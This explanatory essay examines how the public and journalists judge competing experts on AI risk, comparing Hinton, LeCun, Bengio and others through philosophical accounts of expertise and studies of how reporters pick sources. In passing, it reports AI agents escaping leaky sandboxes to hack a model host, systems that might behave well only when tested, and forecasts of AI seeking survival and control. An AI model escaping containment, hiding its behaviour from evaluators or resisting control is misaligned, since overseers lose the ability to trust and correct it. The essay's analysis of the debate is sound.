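# Who counts as an expert on AI risk: media selection, platform and credibility when prominent researchers disagree

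## Why the public has to choose between AI researchers

AI risk here means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, though people sometimes also use the phrase for discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Some of the best-known researchers in the field think the chance is high enough to justify tight limits on new systems or a halt to their development, while others of equal scientific standing think it is negligible. Both groups make their case on television, in newspapers and before parliaments, where most of the audience cannot check the technical claims.

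The researchers who founded modern AI disagree about its risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, which trains layered networks of artificial neurons on data and is the basis of today's AI boom. Journalists call the three men the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun is the only one of them who is not deeply concerned about its risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

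The shared award may be a reason to believe these three researchers over someone without it, but it gives a listener no reason to believe one of them over another. The judges also honoured them for making neural networks learn, not for predicting what much more capable networks would do.

### The positions in late 2026

Hinton left Google in 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. On 9 September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, the question came up because the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic the day before with a public warning. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes Hinton's reply: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really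 knows how to give a sensible estimate, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%.

Derbyshire read the 10% back to him without the decade, he said yes, and she said "Wow... oh my God." Hinton does think the danger is close, though. In the same interview, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he said that he used to expect such a catastrophe in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. But he has also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. There is some tension between saying that and calling 1% foolish.

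LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and then founded AMI Labs, which works on AI for the physical world. In a headline on 1 October 2026, *Fortune* reported that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the interview, the phrase refers to a run of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits their makers had set. He also said he was not worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline is broadly fair, but the two claims differ because a person could be unworried by this year's accidents and still fear later systems. On 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, 박 (2026) reported from Seoul in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present systems are not clever enough to control people, and that because progress comes gradually across many fields, no superhuman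 AI will suddenly appear and rule.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and the dangers they pose. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon" and that deploying them was not acceptable. He has also described the present course as Russian roulette with humanity. His warnings are close to Hinton's, but in a 2023 report carried by TRT World he called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and put himself on the optimistic side, while insisting that the dangers were very serious.

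Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, is a businessman and not an AI researcher. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. Read literally, this does not contradict Hinton, since someone could consistently believe in a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and almost none by 2030. But Huang has also criticized Hinton's estimates directly. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Hinton's usual range, 10% to 20% over the coming decades, is "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong.

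Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, is far more alarmed than Hinton. He and his colleague Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain of that outcome if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, but they leave open whether companies will. Hinton's 10% estimate doesn't depend on that condition, so comparing the two estimates directly exaggerates how much he and Yudkowsky disagree, although they do disagree.

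Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Gebru studied the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before companies sold them widely, and Google forced her out in 2020. Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, lost her post in the aftermath. In that 2023 report, Mitchell said Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off." Her remark is more than three years old and predates the incidents now widely reported in the news, but the position persists. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and Gebru is among the people pictured.

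### What they disagree about

Researchers have separate disputes about what AI will be able to do, whether people can keep it under control, and what governments and companies should do about it. A single percentage makes these sound like one dispute, but a researcher can be right about one and wrong about another.

Researchers disagree less about what today's systems can do than headlines suggest. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report concludes that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, which is roughly what LeCun said in Seoul. They disagree more about what comes next. Bengio has said that human-level AI, which researchers once expected in decades or centuries, might be only a few years away. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think human-level ability is a limit for AI. LeCun thinks current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that understanding the physical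 world and predicting what happens in it will require a wholly new kind of system.

LeCun does make an exception for mathematics and software development. This matters because the fast route to superhuman AI that worries Yudkowsky and several researchers at Anthropic runs through software. AI systems that are good at programming would help to build better AI systems, and years of research might shrink to weeks. Most of the alarm about the next decade loses its basis if LeCun is right that this cannot outrun slow progress everywhere else, but his point about gradual progress is much less reassuring if skill at software is enough by itself.

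In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun and Hinton drew opposite lessons about control from the attack. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, that the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing) were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". In his *Guardian* interview, which Constantin summarises, Hinton recalled that only a few years earlier people had thought the idea of rogue agents communicating among themselves was fantasy, and said that all of it had since come true. According to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, he has compared the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and regards it as a warning of worse to come.

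Nobody in this debate disputes that the hack happened, and it fits both readings. Engineers can repair a leaky sandbox, but engineers at one of the leading AI companies also built it, and a more capable system would presumably have done more with the leak. The deeper question is whether future systems will have aims of their own. Hinton expects a superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, Fortune (2025) reported, and he thinks developers should give it something like a maternal instinct towards humans so that it does not want to dominate them. Yudkowsky argues that the goals specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. LeCun responds that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. Huang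 also treats safety as an engineering problem, though he has said that laboratories without control of their systems should not ship them, which is consistent with Bengio's position.

People who assess the risk similarly can still favour different policies. Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter in October 2026 calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. Yudkowsky wants a hard stop on training superhuman systems, and wrote in 2023 that countries breaking limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. Huang wants companies to put more engineering effort into safety and to be held accountable under existing law before legislators write new rules. LeCun accepts safety standards but opposes a slowdown. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di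 Anthropic Dario Amodei*, notes that LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

People can judge part of this last dispute without technical knowledge. Hinton defends his concern by saying that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. Any adult can assess that argument and see that it is incomplete, because forgoing AI also means forgoing any benefits it would bring, and one country's refusal may not stop its development. But ordinary listeners can't work out for themselves whether 10% is the right figure.

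### The novice's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this predicament in general terms in *Experts* (Goldman 2001). He defines an expert, roughly, as someone who knows many more truths about a domain than most people do and can apply that knowledge to new questions. A novice cannot judge the domain's technical claims directly, because they either have no opinion about them or lack the confidence to rely on one. On AI risk, most journalists, officials and readers are novices. The novice/two-expert problem arises when two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which of them deserves more belief, without first becoming an expert.

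Researchers can use their own knowledge of the subject to judge a colleague's claims, but a novice cannot. When two experts contradict each other, the novice also cannot rely on the principle, held by some philosophers, that a listener may accept what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. Hearing both arguments is not enough either, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. LeCun's claim that a language model cannot understand the physical world and Yudkowsky's claim that trained-in goals will not last are both esoteric. Even a novice who accepted every premise would struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

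Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman then asks whether a novice can check intellectual experts in a similar way. AI risk is a hard case for the comparison because the event in dispute has not happened.

A government that waits for the researchers to agree still has to choose a policy in the meantime. Doing nothing is close to what Huang recommends, and halting development is what Yudkowsky recommends.

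People tend to believe whoever is in front of them. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* retells a scene from the *Fortune* interview, which took place in a New York café. A woman at the next table, who didn't know who LeCun was, learned that he was an eminent AI scientist and asked him whether AI was going to kill us. If she had asked Hinton instead, she would have heard a very different answer and had just as good a reason to believe it.

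LeCun had credibility with her before he spoke on the subject. Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker, which may be more or less than the speaker's reliability warrants. Much of it comes from a platform, which is any outlet, post, title or event that gives a speaker an audience and implies that the speaker is worth hearing. *Newsnight* is a platform, and so are a Nobel Prize and the top job at Nvidia. Hinton is open about using his. According to iefimerida, he says in a film about AI that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to stake all of it on this. He earned that reputation through research on neural networks and is using it to support a forecast about their consequences.

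Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in place of direct judgement, and does not claim that the list is complete:

- the arguments that each expert gives for one view and against the other;
- the agreement of other experts with one side, which surveys of researchers try to measure;
- appraisals of each expert by people qualified to make them, including formal credentials;
- the interests and biases of each expert on the question;
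- each expert's track record.

The people in this dispute already use several items on Goldman's list against one another. Huang attacks Hinton's record of prediction. In a CNN interview described in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), Hinton suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in fast development. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push. According to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, he also tells the public not to listen to chief executives, because they gain by stressing how powerful their products are. His warning is reasonable, but he has a commercial interest too, as the founder of a company that hopes to replace those products. A novice using Goldman's list has to apply each item to every speaker, starting with the one who raised it.

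## What would make someone an expert on AI risk

People who call Hinton or LeCun an expert on AI risk may mean that he knows more about it than others do, or only that everyone treats him as an expert. Goldman's definition describes objective expertise, which depends on what a person knows and can work out. It requires more than being slightly better informed than a public that is mostly wrong. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly.

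Objective expertise on AI risk is harder to check than reputation, because nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Either Hinton or LeCun must be badly wrong about the danger, and by Goldman's strict definition, whichever of them is wrong is not an expert on it, however much he knows about neural networks. Goldman concedes that some people will find this too harsh, and he allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. This weaker kind of expertise is the most that anyone can demonstrate on AI risk today.

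Other philosophers don't require experts to be right. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines experts as people with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. By this standard, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. Hinton and LeCun could likewise both be experts while contradicting each other.

Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, uses a similar definition but adds that the evidence and skill must make the person's judgements good enough in absolute terms. He contrasts Ptolemy, an expert astronomer in his time, with Franz Gall, who was never an expert because he judged personality from the shape of people's skulls, which nobody can do competently. Someone who has read everything on AI risk might be like Ptolemy, working competently with a theory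 that better evidence will replace, or like Gall. LeCun more or less puts the specialists with Gall when he uses the phrase "science fiction". Whether that is fair depends on whether they have any method that produces right answers, which differs from one part of the subject to another.

### Explaining a field and contributing to it

Philosophers also disagree about what experts are for. In his later work, Goldman defined experts by what they can do for laypeople, such as solving problems that laypeople could not solve alone. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, objects that this definition includes some people who aren't experts and excludes some who are. A grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe has helped him, but she is no expert on fish. A chemist who makes discoveries but can barely hold a conversation is still an expert on chemistry. Croce concludes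 that what makes someone an expert is the capacity to advance a field.

Croce also argues that true beliefs are not enough. He imagines a ski instructor with a remarkable memory who learns the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an exam. The instructor now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he doesn't understand how they fit together and couldn't answer a new question. Croce therefore requires experts to have understanding, along with habits such as curiosity and perseverance that turn it into research.

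If Croce is right, a researcher who speaks clearly on television has shown a talent for teaching, but a poor performance there is no evidence about the quality of their research. But Croce's definition has a gap. Grundmann points out that mathematicians have enabled enormous progress in biology and economics without being biologists or economists. Similarly, the inventors of deep learning made most current AI safety research possible, which does not by itself make them experts on safety.

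The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a more practical distinction in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and disputes without that ability. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for years. Reading papers is a poor substitute because papers rarely show which results insiders take seriously.

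Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. As a test, he and a physicist wrote answers to the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins's.

This makes it possible to describe a speaker on AI risk more precisely than as "expert" or "not an expert". A policy adviser who talks to engineers every week may have interactional expertise in machine learning. A pioneer of machine learning who has never followed the arguments in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, may lack even interactional expertise in that field. However, passing Collins and Evans's test doesn't show that someone is right or can do the field's practical work, since Collins could pass for a physicist but could not have built a detector.

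### The questions inside the question

The claim that AI could cause human extinction depends on several smaller claims, and no single kind of training covers them all. The philosopher Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, describes the same problem with the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020. Governments said they were following the experts, meaning epidemiologists. But a lockdown also affects jobs and mental health, which epidemiologists have no special knowledge of, so people were treating partial expertise as if it covered the whole decision.

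It also matters whether a person's work reveals their mistakes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition, because Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds. They also warned that professionals may have good intuitions about some parts of their job and bad ones about others, usually without noticing the difference.

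Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask how fast AI capabilities will grow, with help from people who understand chips, electricity and investment. They get excellent feedback on small questions, because they can see whether a change to a network makes it learn better, and each new model tests somebody's guess about what was coming. But nobody can check a forecast for 2036 until then, and being right about next year's models does not give someone practice at forecasting a decade ahead.

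How trained systems will behave is also a question for machine learning, but particularly for alignment researchers and people who test models. They can run an experiment on a model and repeat it the same afternoon. But they have no feedback on systems more capable than themselves, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. For these cases, researchers fall back on analogy and on arguments about what any capable agent would want. Fileva suggests that when specialists refine their positions for years without converging, outsiders may be watching a clash of intuitions, which no one's expertise covers. That described the debate about AI motives reasonably well when it was wholly theoretical, but it fits less well now that researchers can test some of the disputed behaviour.

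Judging the risk of AI misuse requires different expertise. Security specialists know what attackers can do with a hacking tool, and they learn quickly because real attacks happen every day and either work or fail. Virologists and biosecurity researchers know which steps in making a biological weapon are hard. Their laboratory work gives them feedback, but biological attacks are so rare that hardly anyone can learn from experience who would attempt one or how often an attempt would succeed.

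Another question is how firms and states would react, including whether a company would delay a profitable product after a warning and whether rival governments could agree on limits. Political scientists, economists, historians and former officials have relevant training, but they get slow feedback on their judgments, and it is hard to interpret because events cannot be rerun under different conditions. Kahneman and Klein list long-range political forecasting among the activities in which experience does not produce reliable intuition. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe depends on how firms and states would react, and a computer scientist has no professional advantage in predicting that.

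Finally, someone has to combine the answers into one probability. For a single route to extinction, in which companies build AI more capable than people (A), the AI pursues aims that conflict with human survival (B) and people fail to stop it (C), the calculation is:

P(extinction by this route) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Invented numbers show how sensitive the result is. Someone who gives the three steps 50%, 40% and 50% arrives at 10%. Someone who gives them 20%, 10% and 20% arrives at 0.4%, and someone who gives each 90% arrives at about 73%. The first two might sound only moderately far apart if they discussed one step at a time, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 25.

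Much of the difficulty in estimating C comes from the word "given". The estimator has to imagine a world in which a very capable system with dangerous aims already exists, so the earlier precautions have failed. Someone who instead estimates the chance of stopping a typical system will get too low a risk. Splitting the scenario into more steps makes this error worse, because each extra multiplication shrinks the result. Carelessly listing more separate routes to disaster can also inflate the total. Trained forecasters and risk analysts practise this sort of reasoning and get feedback on it, but the feedback comes from elections and product launches because there are no past human extinctions to learn from.

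None of this expertise settles what to do about the risk. Fileva gives the example of an oncologist, who can tell a patient how much chemotherapy would reduce the chance of her cancer returning but has no special authority on how much she should mind losing months of work. Likewise, a researcher who knew for certain that the risk was 10% would have no special authority on how much benefit would justify it. Fileva hopes that separating values from facts will shrink many disputes between experts. It would help with the argument over halting AI development, but it would do little to resolve the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because they disagree about what will happen.

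### When a researcher leaves home ground

Ballantyne uses the term epistemic trespassing for what happens when people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they are not. His argument concerns what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert confidently accepts an answer to a hybridized question.
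2. The expert knows that another field has relevant evidence, or skills for interpreting it, and that they fall short of expertise there.
3. They have therefore formed the judgement without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer such a question.
5. So they have reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence.

Ballantyne's conclusion is about how confident people should be in their answers to questions outside their field. He does not object to them investigating those questions, and his argument does not show that their answers are false.

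Hinton's 10% estimate fits the first three steps, because it depends on politics and security as well as on neural networks. His admission that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate is in line with Ballantyne's advice. His dismissal of 1% is not, because choosing between 1% and 10% depends on the parts of the question outside his field.

LeCun fits the same steps when he says that he is not worried at all about extinction, though he has a possible defence that Hinton lacks. An argument for extinction risk fails if any event it depends on is impossible, so a computer scientist who could show that one was impossible would not need to know anything about diplomacy. Ballantyne accepts in principle that evidence from a single field might settle a hybridized question, but he thinks that this is rare and that anyone who believes they have such evidence should ask why the debate is still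 going on. Bengio and Hinton have the same training as LeCun and are not convinced. LeCun's technical case is also mainly against language models, which his own company hopes to replace. If the company succeeds, the limits of language models won't show that its systems are harmless, and LeCun will need an argument about control and about how people use those systems.

Neither man can easily claim that the other fields have nothing to contribute, which is another defence Ballantyne considers. It works against astrology, but to use it against a serious field, a person has to learn enough about that field to show that its methods are no good. Ballantyne observes that researchers are often too dismissive of work they don't do themselves. That applies to a machine-learning researcher who dismisses alignment theory without reading it, and to an alignment theorist who thinks machine-learning researchers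 can't teach him anything about how networks behave.

He expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. In a study of how people read conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution, historians of other periods did worse than specialists in American history but better than high school students. Skills generally help less the more a new task differs from the ones people learned them on, and they can also mislead. Researchers gave pupils a set of arithmetic problems that included one asking the age of a ship's captain who had 26 sheep and 10 goats aboard. About three quarters of the pupils gave a number, although the problem gave no information about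 his age.

When a pioneer of neural networks discusses how a future network might behave, he is probably in the position of the other historians. His skills are relevant, though someone who studies that behaviour every day may have better ones. Whether Washington and Beijing will agree on limits is a question further from his field, and Ballantyne would ask him for a record of good judgement on such questions.

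### A subject without a home field

One objection to this argument is that if AI risk belongs to no single field, everybody who discusses it is trespassing, so the accusation cannot help anyone choose between them. Ballantyne accepts that trespassing is widespread. He suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and he recommends that they check their answers with colleagues from the other fields.

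Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the skills and evidence to justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know whom they ought to defer to and take those people's opinions seriously. A novice can look for signs of this. For example, a computer scientist who explains what virologists think about biological weapons, and where he disagrees with them, is behaving better than one who ignores virology.

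*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that an expert witness who strays outside their field has still trespassed, even if they say they are no longer speaking as an expert. In court, a judge can exclude that testimony. Television viewers have to notice for themselves when Hinton or LeCun moves from how neural networks learn to how governments will behave, and the speaker's tone of voice may not change when he does.

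Researchers who work on AI risk full-time are another natural choice of expert, since they know the arguments better than computer scientists from outside the field do. But many of them chose the work because they were already worried. If nearly all specialists in a subject believed its central claim before they began, their believing it afterwards is weak evidence that the claim is true. Philosophy of religion has a similar problem, since believers are more likely to take it up.

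*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) shows how prior concern can shape research. It classifies doubts about AI risk, draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests interventions that might reduce those doubts among AI researchers. Trying to reduce the doubts makes sense if they are wrong. However, the parallel holds only if the evidence for AI risk is as strong as the evidence other sceptics reject, and the doubters dispute that it is.

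The same selection affects the people who build AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to spend a career building it, so those who build it are presumably less worried than equally clever people who chose not to. Some did join because they were worried and wanted safer people in charge. Neither group's average opinion is neutral. A novice can give more weight to results that do not depend on who produced them, such as an experiment that an unworried researcher could repeat, and to specialists who have changed their minds in either direction.

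### Six kinds of speaker

The table describes typical cases, and individuals can straddle several rows.

| Speaker | Can usually contribute on | Usually depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning pioneer | how networks learn, and what they may soon be able to do | biology, security, politics |
| Laboratory chief executive | the company's plans and unpublished results | much of the technical detail, and how other firms and states will act |
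| Self-taught alignment theorist | arguments about how very capable systems might behave | experimental results, misuse, politics |
| AI ethics scholar | harm from systems already in use, and how companies respond to it | the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist |
| Security specialist | break-ins, containment, what attackers can do | the pace of AI, biology |
| Trained forecaster | turning evidence into probabilities and revising them | nearly all of the subject matter |

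Chief executives of AI companies are hard to classify as experts. Some ran research teams before they ran companies, and they all see results before the public does. But a chief executive may be answering from a briefing. Grundmann imagines a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer almost any mathematical question correctly and immediately because his friend is a famous mathematician. Max is worth asking, but he isn't a mathematician and couldn't say where his friend's reasoning was weak. An executive who repeats what the safety team told him is in the same position, except that he also has a product to sell.

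A self-taught theorist may be an expert but struggle to show it to laypeople. The definitions of Goldman, Ballantyne and Croce don't require a degree, and Yudkowsky, who has none, was writing about the control of superhuman AI long before most professors took an interest in it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, also largely self-taught, was a mathematician before any institution recognised him as one. But Fileva points out that a layperson had no good reason to believe it until other mathematicians recognised him. Many confident autodidacts lack Ramanujan's ability. Mathematicians could check his results, whereas nobody can yet check whether a superhuman AI would behave as Yudkowsky predicts.

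Gebru and Mitchell both trained as technical researchers, so they are critics from within the field of AI. Their best-supported claims concern discrimination and other damage from existing systems, where the evidence comes in quickly. Their argument that talk of extinction distracts people from that damage is about public attention. It could be right whether the risk of extinction is large or small, so a novice can't use it to judge the size of that risk.

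Security specialists appear in this debate less often than their knowledge justifies. LeCun's remark that incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are "totally preventable" is a claim about containment, and people who build and break sandboxes for a living can judge it better than someone who designs neural networks. They can also judge better than Hinton how much worse the next escape might be. But they are in much the same position as other educated readers when judging whether AI will surpass people by 2036.

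Forecasters have the skill that Ballantyne's definition requires, but not much of the evidence. They can notice when a computer scientist's probabilities are inconsistent, but they have to get most of their information from the people they are correcting. Their track record would show how well this has worked.

### What degrees, prizes and citations show

Credentials are how other experts vouch for someone. Goldman assumes that the people who award a degree are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and accepts what they regard as its basic facts. Fileva thinks that institutional signs such as training, employment and prizes are a layperson's best means of identifying experts, though she warns that they don't show what each person is an expert about. No credential certifies expertise in AI risk as a whole. A doctorate in machine learning certifies some competence in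 machine learning, but the holder may never have studied any arguments about catastrophe.

Grundmann is more doubtful. He notes that certificates, prizes and citation counts mainly reflect past expertise. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts are also flawed because researchers often cite controversial papers and literature surveys, neither of which has to be correct. Acceptance by a journal shows less than people assume, since reviewers can think a paper is important and well argued without believing its conclusion. A long list of publications in the right area is still decent evidence that a person knows the area, but it can't settle whom to trust when Hinton and LeCun disagree, because both have one.

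By May 2015, several articles had claimed that celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI while the people who built it did not. That month Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied with an argument from prestige. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed eminent researchers who took the subject seriously. He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term "singularity", a point at which machines would begin to outpace human control or understanding.

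Alexander's list named ten contemporary researchers, including Stuart Russell, coauthor of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. It also included Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who had both written decades earlier about machines overtaking people. The list refuted the claim that no real AI researcher was concerned, but it could not show what share of researchers were concerned, because Alexander had chosen people for their opinions as well as their standing. He accused the other side of being selective too, saying it kept quoting "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers", including LeCun.

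The people on the list also held different views. Russell wanted research on keeping AI under control. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to supersede humanity and welcomed them as its heirs. Marcus Hutter's quoted passage is about whether intelligence would explode, and hardly about preventing a disaster. A reader who counted twelve eminent people in support of "AI risk" would have been adding up different claims. Hinton and Bengio, now the most eminent of the worried researchers, were not on the list.

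Alexander worried that readers would see two hostile camps. He thought believers and sceptics both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and both opposed bans on research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised Alexander's article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and was encouraged by how little controversy there was. That description no longer fits the debate, in which Yudkowsky demands a halt and LeCun opposes even a slowdown.

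Oren Etzioni, another well-known AI researcher, later made the opposite appeal. He surveyed AI researchers and argued that their answers refuted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned of the danger. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had not addressed the book's explanation of why superhuman AI would be dangerous. The reply is fair in that an argument's validity does not depend on the job title of whoever makes it, but a novice who cannot assess the argument still has to rely on job titles.

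Prizes may even do some harm. Scientists joke about "Nobel disease", the tendency of some laureates to promote strange ideas outside the work that won them the prize. The standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and prevent colds. Trials did not support these claims, and he accused the medical establishment of fraud. Ballantyne adds that vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign and made fortunes.

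Critics of Hinton sometimes point out that other Nobel laureates have gone astray outside their fields. This argument is weak, because people remember those laureates and nobody counts the ones who spoke sensibly outside their field or kept quiet. Hinton's warnings also came before his Nobel Prize, and they concern the technology he won it for, so they are much closer to his expertise than vitamins were to Pauling's. If a great prize were a reason to distrust a scientist's opinions about AI risk, LeCun's Turing Award would also count against his reassurance.

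Other laureates have done some good by writing outside their field. Erwin Schrödinger, who won the physics prize in 1933, published a book on biology in 1944 and began it by apologising for writing about a subject he had not mastered. James Watson and Francis Crick both later credited the book with drawing them towards the structure of DNA, which they solved in 1953. Much of the book's detail was wrong or already known to biologists.

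## How journalists choose whom to quote

Few people look up a researcher's degrees, prizes or citation counts before forming an opinion about AI. They hear from the researchers journalists choose to quote, and that choice usually depends more on the practical demands of a journalist's working day than on the researchers' publications.

Journalists usually seek out the experts they quote. Albæk (2011), in *The interaction between experts and journalists in news journalism*, studied Denmark's three largest national newspapers for a month in 2003, contacting reporters and experts on the day an article mentioning experts appeared. The journalist had made the first approach in about 90% of cases and the expert in 1% to 2%. These figures are more than twenty years old and cover every subject in the news, so they don't show how actively AI researchers seek publicity today. They do suggest that a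 researcher may appear in the papers often simply because reporters keep calling.

### Who gets the call

A deadline rules out most potential sources before a journalist weighs anything else. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) imagines a reporter working alone on a Sunday who has to write quickly about new dietary guidelines. He expects the reporter to call someone already publicly known for having opinions on diet. A reporter with two hours to explain an escaped AI agent would probably do the same.

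Familiar sources are also a safer choice for journalists. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, interviewed 17 UK technology journalists and concluded that looking for new sources takes time and may not produce a usable quote. Several also had traffic targets to meet. One said that broadcasters who find somebody with a plausible manner tend to stick with that person, perhaps for too long.

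Journalists also favour experts who are easy to reach. *When scientific experts come to be media stars* (Neresini, Giardullo and colleagues, 2023) lists accessibility among the media's criteria, meaning whether scientists reply to messages, how fast, and how complicated they are to deal with. Universities try to make their experts accessible. On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of AI and the need to protect whistleblowers. The next day, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024) offered reporters nine faculty members, mainly to discuss what the US Senate might do. They included specialists in law, misinformation and election campaigns, and none of the nine descriptions mentioned catastrophic risk. A reporter in a hurry could still have used the list to find a professor to quote in a story about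 AI's threats to humanity.

A scientist's manner strongly influences whether journalists quote them. In *Selected by expertise?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Attar and Lehmkuhl cite a 1977 book by Rae Goodell, who found that the scientists in the news had a certain charisma, were easy to reach, made clear statements and were active outside science, in politics and public controversy.

Reporters also want someone who will take a position, so researchers who are unsure about AI risk are at a disadvantage. NDTV Profit put Hinton's 10% estimate in its headline, which it would not have done for a researcher who offered only Hinton's caveat that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate.

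Sometimes a reporter knows the conclusion before calling any experts. Norms of objectivity stop journalists from stating it themselves, so they look for an expert who will. According to Time, Albæk found that this can be a big factor in the choice. Time adds that a reporter who doesn't get the wanted answer can always try another expert. Readers never learn about the calls that produced no quote. On AI risk, a reporter can call LeCun for a story about needless panic or Hinton for one about reckless companies.

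The Danish experts mostly supplied background and helped the journalist work out what an event meant, so some of them presumably changed the story. *Relying on Experts*, from a Macmillan textbook, notes that other reporters often set quotes against each other to create conflict, which can produce false balance if one side has much better evidence. Hinton and LeCun are well suited to such stories because they shared a prize and disagree sharply about AI risk.

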